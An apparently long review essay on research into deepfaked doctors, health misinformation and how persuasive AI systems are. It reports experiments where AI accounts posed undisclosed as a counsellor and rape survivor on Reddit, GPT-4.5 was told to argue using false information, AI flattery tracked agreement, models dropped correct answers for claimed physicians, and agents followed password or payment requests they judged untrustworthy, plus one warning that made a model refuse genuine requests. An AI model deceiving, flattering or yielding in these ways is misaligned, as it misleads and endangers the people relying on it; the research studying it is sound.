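Warnings might work differently on medical claims. A fake confession isn't evidence of guilt, so a viewer who knows it is fake should ignore it. But whether fruit starves a tumour doesn't depend on who says so. A viewer who learns that Dr Gómez is AI-generated loses her reason to trust him, but she may still find his explanation plausible, and the warning doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

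### Whether video persuades more than text

People could always put a doctor's name on a false claim. To show that deepfakes make this problem worse, an experiment has to compare them with text or another older format. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed research published up to April 2024 and found 22 relevant papers, only six of which made this comparison.

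In two of the six studies, participants found false messages more credible as deepfakes than in the other formats. In another two, deepfakes were no more credible than text. The last two measured false memories and found that text created them about as well as deepfakes did. None of the 22 papers checked whether any effect lasted. The review gives little support to the common assumption that video has a large advantage, but it doesn't prove that video has none, because counting studies this way gives small and large ones equal weight.

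*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a later experiment with 443 participants, reached a similar result. It used deepfakes that the researchers had made about invented political scandals. The videos gave some people false memories of the scandals and in some cases reduced their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. But the videos weren't consistently more effective than text.

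The evidence on health is slightly more worrying. Lee and Hameleers (2024), in *Effects of health related deepfakes on misperceptions*, compared a deepfake about preventing cancer with a written version. The deepfake led to more false beliefs, but it didn't change how willing people were to check the facts. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* points out that the difference in beliefs was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. Such adjustments are a normal way to reduce noise, but a result that depends on one is weaker.

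A deepfake of Sanjay Gupta may therefore persuade each viewer only slightly more than an invented quotation from him would. It could still persuade more people in total, because someone scrolling through a feed may stop for a familiar face and ignore a paragraph of text. Laboratory experiments don't measure this, since participants have to watch or read what they are given. But one study in the review by Ching and colleagues found that people were more willing to share deepfakes than cruder edited videos or fake audio.

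### Synthetic doctors

Most experiments with AI-generated doctors have tested whether they can give good advice, not whether they can deceive. They suggest that viewers may respond less favorably to an avatar because it is artificial. In *The detachment of responsibility*, Wang, Wu and Ni (2026) showed 211 people in China a message recommending screening for pancreatic cancer. It came either from a real person or from that person's digital avatar, and the speaker was either a doctor or a blogger. People who saw the avatar were less inclined to get screened.

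Wang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility: participants thought the avatar was less accountable for its advice than the human, and this gap was larger for the doctor than for the blogger. A real doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose a licence, so viewers have reason to care whether a real person is responsible for the advice. Fake doctors avoid this disadvantage if viewers think they are real people, so their makers have a reason not to label them as AI.

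But viewers don't always trust a doctor less when they know it is AI-generated. In a pilot study, *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, participants rated an avatar as highly trustworthy although they knew it was AI-generated. Those who had seen deepfakes before rated it 5–10% higher than the others did, so experience with deepfakes doesn't necessarily make people suspicious. These participants were also more confident that they could spot a fake.

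An AI presenter's appearance can also affect how persuasive it is. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 434 women with low literacy. Some watched an AI presenter who looked like a member of their own community correct common false beliefs about women's health, and others watched a presenter with a neutral appearance do the same. On a scale from −1 to 1, rejection of the false beliefs rose by 0.12 with the matched presenter and 0.06 with the neutral one. Both gains are small, and these presenters gave accurate information, but someone selling a false cure could match a presenter to an audience in the same way.

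*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people trusted AI doctors more if they looked older. A real doctor's age is some evidence of experience, because experience takes years to acquire, but someone generating an AI doctor can easily make it look older.

A trustworthy face doesn't make advice more persuasive on every kind of question. *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used deepfake software to animate computer-generated faces that people found trustworthy, neutral or untrustworthy, and presented them as advisers on a perceptual task. People doing such a task can check the advice against what they see, but a patient can't check a claim that a fruit treats cancer by looking at the fruit.

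Xie and Li (2026), in *Fake News Has a New Author, Can You Spot the Lie?*, tested 120 people on written, AI-generated health news. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, participants had more trouble detecting the deception when the news came from a high-authority source, and less when the source had low authority or the article took a rational tone. Emotional articles were harder to detect, particularly in traditional media.

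The review describes the participants' task both as detecting AI-generated news and as identifying misleading content, which are different skills. If participants were judging whether the news was misleading, the result fits Spearing and colleagues' finding that the GP's title made people rely more on a false video. If they were judging whether AI had written it, the two experiments conflict, because the GP's title didn't affect whether people thought the video was fake. Text may offer fewer clues than video, leaving readers to guess from the source. In either case, the experiment needs to be repeated because it had only 120 participants.

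### How well people spot synthetic people

Older studies found that people were bad at spotting deepfakes. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes one in which participants watched several clips of Tom Cruise. Of the participants who weren't warned that there might be a deepfake, 33% of those who saw one noticed something unusual, compared with 34% of those who saw only real clips. Of those who were warned, 78.4% failed to identify the fake. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the software has changed so much.

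Newer papers can also be based on old videos. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which an actor explained how viruses work. In one, the researchers replaced his face, his voice or both with synthetic ones. The synthetic face was only 256 pixels wide and had visible flaws. Even so, people who saw the fully synthetic version rated the message 5.64 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 6.18 for the real recording, and learned just as much from it.

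The flaws may have lowered credibility partly because they made the video look bad, not because they suggested fraud. In another experiment, the researchers laid a faint moving copy of the picture over the real recording. Although this involved no AI, it also lowered the credibility rating, from 6.2 to 5.8. Better software should remove most of the flaws and most of this small disadvantage. Real doctors who film themselves badly on a phone may then look less credible than invented ones.

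When Wegmann and colleagues asked whether someone had digitally altered the video, 54% said yes to the fully synthetic version and 14% said yes to the real one. That is better than guessing, but it wouldn't help much in a feed where most videos are real. If 10 videos in 100 were synthetic, a viewer with these rates would suspect about five of them and about 13 real ones, so roughly 70% of the videos she suspected would be genuine.

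Cloned voices are also hard to recognise. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites research by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook a clone for the real person's voice about 80% of the time and recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. Subject expertise gives only limited protection. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists distinguished real X-rays from AI-generated ones with 75% accuracy for one AI system's images and 70% for another's. A patient who sees a "before and after" X-ray in a supplement advert would probably do worse.

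People may find it harder to spot synthetic speakers with unfamiliar accents. In their first experiment, Spearing and colleagues gave the same AI-generated witness either a British or an Indian accent. British participants believed the Indian-accented version more and were less likely to think it was a deepfake. The researchers had expected them to trust it less, based on earlier research on prejudice against foreign accents. They suggest that people notice small faults more easily in an accent they know well.

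Because research takes years to publish, these results mostly describe software that is no longer the best available. Current AI videos are probably harder to spot, though viewers have also had more practice. The rates also come from people whom researchers had asked to look for fakery, whereas someone watching a video about fruit may never wonder whether the doctor is real.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

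Participants in these studies knew they were taking part in research, but researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on people without telling them. From late 2024 into 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts claimed false identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

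Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part in the experiment, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. People discussing abuse could have taken advice from an AI posing as a counsellor. A university ethics committee had told the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

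Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In a draft, the researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, and that no user had raised concerns that AI was writing them. This is rare evidence from a real setting, but we can learn little from it about false credentials. The researchers varied how closely the comments were tailored to each user, not whether the commenter claimed to be an expert, so the counsellor's title may have helped, hurt or made no difference. People who post on r/changemyview are also asking to have their minds changed, and giving a delta takes no real effort. The researchers didn't check later whether those people still held their new opinions.

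## Experiments with AI systems as the adviser

The Reddit accounts hid that an AI was writing their comments, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash knows she is consulting an AI, and she may be right to take its answer on trust. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, beat the passing score on practice material for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. Most laypeople would fail that exam, and newer models are much more knowledgeable than GPT-4.

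A rough calculation shows how much a layperson can gain by deferring. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students difficult science and logic questions with two possible answers, and the students got about 49% right. Suppose someone with that score consults a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, regardless of whether she is right. If she follows it on 100 questions, she will get about 5 wrong that she would have got right alone, and about 46 right that she would have got wrong. Feeling sure isn't a good reason to overrule the chatbot either, because when participants were at least 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time.

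A layperson would do better still if she could spot the 10% of answers that the chatbot gets wrong. She can often guess what a person knows from their other knowledge. For example, a friend who is fussy about grammar can probably write a good sentence. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on how people judge chatbots the same way, though a chatbot's strengths don't always go together as a person's would. She therefore needs another way to tell which answers to trust.

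### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, so researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to answers A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question. On such questions, these probabilities are reasonably close to how often the model is right, but users normally see only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed 301 Americans questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were either trivia or taken from difficult academic and professional tests. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now well out of date.

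Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right (the calibration gap). Participants' confidence was also a less reliable guide to which answers were right than the models' own probabilities (the discrimination gap). Standard warnings that AI can make mistakes could narrow the calibration gap by lowering readers' confidence, but they don't identify which answers are wrong.

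In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. They were also more confident when the wording expressed more certainty, much as people are with a confident human speaker. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

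The amount of overconfidence may not carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants couldn't have known this, and the same level of trust might have been about right for an ordinary mix of questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations raised confidence.

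Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that developers could train AI tools to give explanations that help users judge uncertainty. This would help when a model has some internal sign that it may be wrong. But when a model's confidence in a wrong answer is high, an explanation that matches that confidence will make the reader more certain of the wrong answer.

### Learning which advisers to trust

People might also learn from experience whether a chatbot is reliable. To test this, Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 questions alone. In one, students had to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will be on day ten (the answer is day nine). Each student then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser in a chat window. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively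 as it could, using false information if necessary. They told students only that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

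In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% of students switched answers if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. These figures are rough, because each group had only 37 to 44 students. Students had been unsure about the last question, which made switching more likely. A second experiment, with 128 students, gave no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

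The third experiment was larger, with 420 students randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The adviser's task was also harder, because the last question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so any student who switched gave up a correct one. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

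| Type of advice | Feedback on earlier answers | Switched if the adviser had always been right | Switched if it had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students trusted the better adviser much more. Without it, they followed the worse adviser more often (48% versus 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. These students hadn't learned from four conversations which kind of adviser they had, but they hadn't come to prefer bad advice.

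Switching was a sensible bet for the students behind the 67% figure, not necessarily a sign of gullibility, because their own confident answers were so often wrong and the adviser had a good record. Suppose a student thinks an adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is right 95% of the time or a guesser who is right half the time. After four correct answers, the odds that the adviser is an expert are 13 to 1, so she should expect the next answer to be right about 92% of the time. A good record can also make an adviser's rare mistakes more persuasive. Current chatbots are more like this adviser than one who is always wrong.

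Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first two experiments support this, because students followed an untested adviser about as readily as a proven one. The third fits less well, since students who had seen proof that their adviser was reliable followed it far more often than students with the same adviser but no proof. Feedback may therefore build trust as well as reduce it.

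Students had some ability to recognise bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when an adviser disagreed with students who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Across all four experiments, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when people were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about 1 point when they were 50% sure. People seem to need some knowledge of a subject before a false argument sounds wrong to them.

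Students who resisted a false argument didn't become more wary of the adviser. They may have trusted their own answer enough to keep it, but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the first experiment, where feedback showed whether the adviser was right, students rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still followed it on the last question. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

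Outside the laboratory, a person could come to trust a chatbot on tasks she can check, such as fixing a spreadsheet, and then rely on it for medical answers she can't check. The experiments didn't test this, since all five questions were of the same general kind. The students also weren't rewarded for correct answers, and the adviser had been told to make its errors. A chatbot that makes a mistake without being told to may argue for it less skilfully.

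### AI advisers and human ones

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were American adults with an average age of 37, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over the five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also made more difference for the AI. On the last question, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

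The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts. They had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, which was the opposite of their own in almost half of the conversations. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 did so in about 5%. The people being advised therefore had good reason to find the AI more convincing, and the experiment doesn't show that they would prefer it to a human expert.

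The researchers didn't tell participants what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one. Knowing that an adviser is a machine evidently doesn't stop people from following its advice.

Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion. Conversations in which the AI flattered people were more likely to end in agreement, even when the flattery came in its first message. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, although people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

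### Health advice with and without a label

Shekar and colleagues compared AI medical advice with doctors' advice. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged 56% of the AI answers to be highly accurate and put the other 44% in a low-accuracy group. The low-accuracy group included many answers that the physicians had marked "maybe", not just false ones.

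About 100 people took part in each of three experiments. In the first, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they rated answers without knowing the source. They rated the accurate AI answers highest, so they had some ability to recognise good advice. But they rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow them. Length can't explain this, because all three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words.

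Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, identifies the model as GPT-3 and notes that doctors tend to answer on HealthTap voluntarily. Some of their answers look hurried. One about taping fingers for sport contains several typos, while the AI's answer to the same question is tidy. Participants may have preferred the AI's answers because they were written more clearly, rather than because they came from an AI.

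GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the 44% figure doesn't show how often current chatbots are wrong. The finding about readers may still apply, because newer models write at least as fluently and readers still can't tell from the writing whether a diagnosis is right. If errors are now much rarer, deferring to the chatbot is wiser than it was in this study, but patients may be no better at noticing the errors that remain.

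When people are told the source, they still favour humans. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues found that participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found a similar preference among 1,502 American adults in July 2025. They read advice to fictional patients, supposedly from a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The topics included whether to eat eggs on a low-cholesterol diet and whether to go to hospital with chest discomfort.

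For those two topics, participants rated the advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 when it came from the AI nurse and 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT. Describing the AI as a medical specialist therefore gave it no measurable advantage. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Participants rated advice that fitted common expectations 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, even though both were accurate. The gap was wider for chest discomfort, the more serious topic, than for eggs. Judging advice by its plausibility can help people spot an impostor, but here it led them to rate accurate advice as less credible.

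People who distrusted doctors and preferred to manage their own health tended to see the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was small (0.18), and there was no such pattern for ChatGPT. Still, the result suggests that an AI adviser could reach some patients who avoid doctors. Whether that is good for them depends on the quality of the advice. The experiment included no bad advice, so it couldn't show whether they would notice it.

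### Why the forum did better than the chatbot

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland screenshots of four short texts, two true and two false. One of the true texts said that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. One of the false texts promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each participant saw all four as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts, and rated them from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

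| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

People found the false claims more credible in a chatbot conversation than in an article, but the format made no clear difference to how credible they found the true ones. They were about half as good at telling true claims from false ones in the conversation. On average, they still rated the false claims below the midpoint of the scale in every format.

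A general trust in machines doesn't seem to explain these results. Psychologists have proposed a "machine heuristic", by which people assume that computers are objective. But the forum post, which comes from a person, made false claims even more credible than the chatbot did. A general trust in machines should also have raised the ratings of ChatGPT's true claims, which it didn't. People who often used chatbots trusted the ChatGPT texts no more than people who rarely used chatbots.

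A question followed by an answer may make people less critical than an article does. Or the forum post may have gained credibility from its username, which suggested that the writer had health expertise. The article also had a photograph and sharing buttons, which may have made the false claims look like clickbait. Each explanation fits the ratings. With only two false claims, something peculiar to urine therapy or blood pressure could also have affected the result. A fairer test of the machine heuristic would show the same conversation twice and change only whether the answers came from a person or an AI.

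### When the AI disagrees with experts

Unlike these health studies, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) had people choose between an AI and experts who disagreed with it. The 407 participants, all in the UK, read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. A group of experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4.

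The assistant used arguments that the researchers had written in advance, all suggesting that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It didn't tell people how to decide, but it encouraged them to reconsider the budget. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% then rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed their minds in the experts' favour.

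Some versions of the assistant were warm, with praise and emojis, and some tailored their explanations to the participant's job or hobbies. Neither feature measurably changed people's decisions, so an AI apparently doesn't need warmth or personal data to be persuasive. The neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points more on a 100-point scale than the versions that were only warm or only tailored. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more likely to follow the assistant, though they rated its competence lower.

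Yazan and colleagues show that a one-sided reply from an AI can overturn many people's support for an expert recommendation, at least when they have no knowledge of the subject and nothing at stake. They also suggest that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The experts spoke first and never got to answer the assistant's objections, so participants may have moved towards whoever spoke last. No group heard the same objections from a person. The city was also imaginary and neither side was right, so nobody made a worse decision by switching.

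### Faster than a champion debater

An AI might persuade people because it is a machine or because it argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI argues by comparing it with skilled humans, without telling participants which they were talking to. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

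Models from several companies shifted opinions by an average of about 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated. They beat every group of humans, and no individual persuader clearly did better than the AI. The researchers then invited the debaters back for a second study, in which 43 of them could practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They also tested an AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and about as quickly.

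| Persuader | Average words per message | Average time per message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers assigned the restriction at random, this is strong evidence that the AI's lead in text depended on writing more text and writing it faster. The experiment doesn't show why more text persuades people.

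One possible explanation for the AI's persuasiveness is the number of factual claims it made. The researchers had instructed it to persuade by providing information, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. Across the groups in the first two studies, the AI was more persuasive where it made more claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

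Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for this pattern, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each new claim may add a little persuasion, a larger number of claims may make it likelier that one suits the listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Under the first two explanations, people respond to what the claims say rather than to how knowledgeable the speaker seems. Only under the third would the number of claims be a credibility cue, like a title or a white coat. The third explanation fits the finding that longer explanations raised confidence without being more accurate.

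The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation either. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies they made between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Researchers could test whether people treat the number of claims as a sign of expertise by adding true but irrelevant facts to an argument. Such facts give no reason to accept the conclusion, so if people rated the speaker as more knowledgeable and agreed more, they would be treating the facts as a sign of expertise.

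Most of the effect had faded among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The topics were political questions on which reasonable people disagree, and participants had agreed to long conversations with a stranger, so the effect on a patient asking about a treatment could be larger or smaller.

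Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If listeners can't filter out false claims, they depend on the AI to get its facts right, and false credentials can mislead a chatbot too.

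## Whether chatbots see through false authority

Someone who doubts Dr Gómez can ask a chatbot whether four fruits starve cancer. People have trouble noticing a chatbot's errors, so it matters whether a doctor's title or a clinical style can sway the chatbot too. Language models learn from human writing, in which doctors are usually right about medicine, so they could pick up the reputation heuristic. Most tests of this have used models that are small or at least a year old.

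### Errors in a doctor's note

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether 20 language models could identify false medical information in text, using more than 3.4 million prompts, and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where several of the researchers work, they took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each, collected common health myths from Reddit, and used 300 short scenarios that physicians had written. One altered note told patients with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk.

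Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, reports that when the question was worded neutrally, the models accepted 46% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 9% of those from Reddit. Eyal Klang, a senior author, concluded that whether a claim is correct affects the models' answers less than how it is written. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. The models' training data probably included the Reddit myths many times, along with rebuttals, whereas few web pages discuss one of the errors planted in the notes, that hot water activates the ingredients of a laxative. A fairer test would put the same false claim in both a note and a post.

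The researchers also varied the question while keeping the claim the same, which isolates the effect of an endorsement better.

| What the question added | False claims accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32% |
| A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| Ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |
| Many people support the claim | About 12% |

The clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only three percentage points. Popular support lowered it by almost 20 points, perhaps because models have learned to associate appeals to popularity with bad arguments.

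The choice of model mattered much more. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some models, such as Google's small Gemma-3-4B-it, accepted over 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. Models with extra medical training often did worse than general ones. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so even the better results describe an old system.

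### What a title is worth to a model

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested whether models follow a senior expert more than a junior one. The researchers gave 11 small open models exam questions in medicine, law and mathematics, then added one line saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was correct. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did on one set of medical questions. Without any endorsement, it got 54% right.

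| Who endorsed an answer | Model's accuracy if the endorsed answer was right | Model's accuracy if it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-year medical student | 42% | 52% |
| Third-year medical student | 49% | 51% |
| Chief medical resident | 66% | 45% |
| Board-certified physician | 92% | 19% |

The physician's errors did the most damage and made the model more confident in its wrong answers, which Mammen and colleagues call authority bias. But the physician's correct answers also helped the most. If real physicians got 90% of these questions right, a model that responded as in the table would score about 85% with their help, compared with 54% alone. Their advice would raise its score if they were right more than 48% of the time. A model with such low accuracy should therefore defer to a physician, arguably more than this one did.

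The results are weaker evidence about stronger models. Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the options, so even the "reasoning" models could not reason before answering. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, got only 26% right on a set of medical questions with four options, about the same as guessing. The effect of the endorser's rank also wasn't always consistent. On algebra questions, Qwen-2.5-14B became *more* accurate when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer.

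The researchers measured how a model's internal activity differed between answers written in the style of a professor and those in the style of a high-school student, with no titles mentioned. Subtracting this difference made a model better at resisting wrong answers that came with an expert's title. Models may therefore represent expert-sounding prose and expert titles in partly the same way.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared how much human experts and other AI systems influence language models' answers. They asked four models, including Grok-3 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, yes-or-no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered. On questions about a short passage, the models chose the wrong answer about 11% of the time without advice. This rose to 16% when the models were told that nine other language models had all chosen the wrong answer, and to 37% when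 they were told that nine experts had. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models.

The models seldom changed their original answer when one expert and one language model disagreed. When they did change it, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. By design, the expert was wrong in half of these cases.

The models usually kept their own answer. That would be too little deference if nine independent experts, each right 80% of the time, had all disagreed with them, because the experts' combined judgment would shift the odds by a factor of more than 260,000. But the models had only the user's word that any experts existed, and they could read the passage themselves.

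### How much a chatbot should defer

How much a well-calibrated chatbot should change its mind when a claimed expert disagrees depends on what it already knows and on how likely the title is to be real. Suppose it is 90% sure that a claim is false, and a user who says she is a physician insists that it is true. If the chatbot knew she was a physician, and physicians are right about such claims nine times in ten, it should now think the claim 50% likely to be true. If half of the people who say this are impostors who would insist whether or not the claim was true, that probability should be only 16%. If the chatbot had started out 99.9% sure that the claim was false, it should stay more than 99% sure even if it knew the user was a physician.

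Anyone can type "I am a physician," so a chatbot that can't check the title should discount it heavily. But real doctors also use chatbots, and a chatbot that ignored their corrections would miss some of its mistakes. None of these experiments can show whether a model deferred by the right amount, because the researchers decided how often the experts were wrong.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with 500 medical questions and five open models. In some trials, the user made a false claim in the first message. In others, the user contradicted the model after it had answered correctly, which can show whether a model abandons a correct answer.

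Models gave in to the false claim in 2.5% of the first kind of trial and 7.0% of the second. When contradicted, they gave up a correct answer 9.0% of the time if the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% if the user was a layperson. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the researchers estimated that the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high for a claimed physician as for a layperson. Claimed medical students had more influence than claimed nurses, which doesn't fit a simple ranking by expertise.

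Fake sources made models more likely to accept a false claim made in the first message, but less likely to accept one made after they had answered. Models changed their answers after 8.7% of bare contradictions and 5.7% of those that cited invented clinical guidelines. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it showed closer examination of the evidence once the model had given an answer.

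These rates are much lower than in the discharge-note study, perhaps because answering a question directly is easier than noticing one bad sentence in a long note. They also vary widely between models: a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abandoned 21% of its correct answers in deference to supposed physicians, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B abandoned only 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, though its grades agreed closely with those of two human raters, one of them a physician.

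### Doubting a message and acting on it anyway

An AI system that doubts a false message may still follow its instructions. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices from invented organisations, including some requests for passwords or payments. Each model rated a notice's credibility before a user asked it to carry out the request with simulated tools. Depending on the model, they complied 27% to 99% of the time with notices they had rated untrustworthy. Without the rating step, compliance with false notices rose by an average of 15 percentage points, so asking a model to judge a source first seems to give some protection.

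A warning about misinformation reduced the rate of harmful actions by Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the model's compliance with genuine notices from 89% to 48%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 60 points to 41, so the model became more reluctant to act and worse at telling genuine notices from misinformation. The warning improved the discernment of the older Gemma-2-27B, whose gap grew from 27 points to 40.

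### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanović Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser". One paper thanks colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and states that the whole paper is made up.

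A reader who saw only the abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) would have had less warning. It calls bixonimania "a recently identified dermatological condition" and describes a trial with fifty participants, but it gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red.

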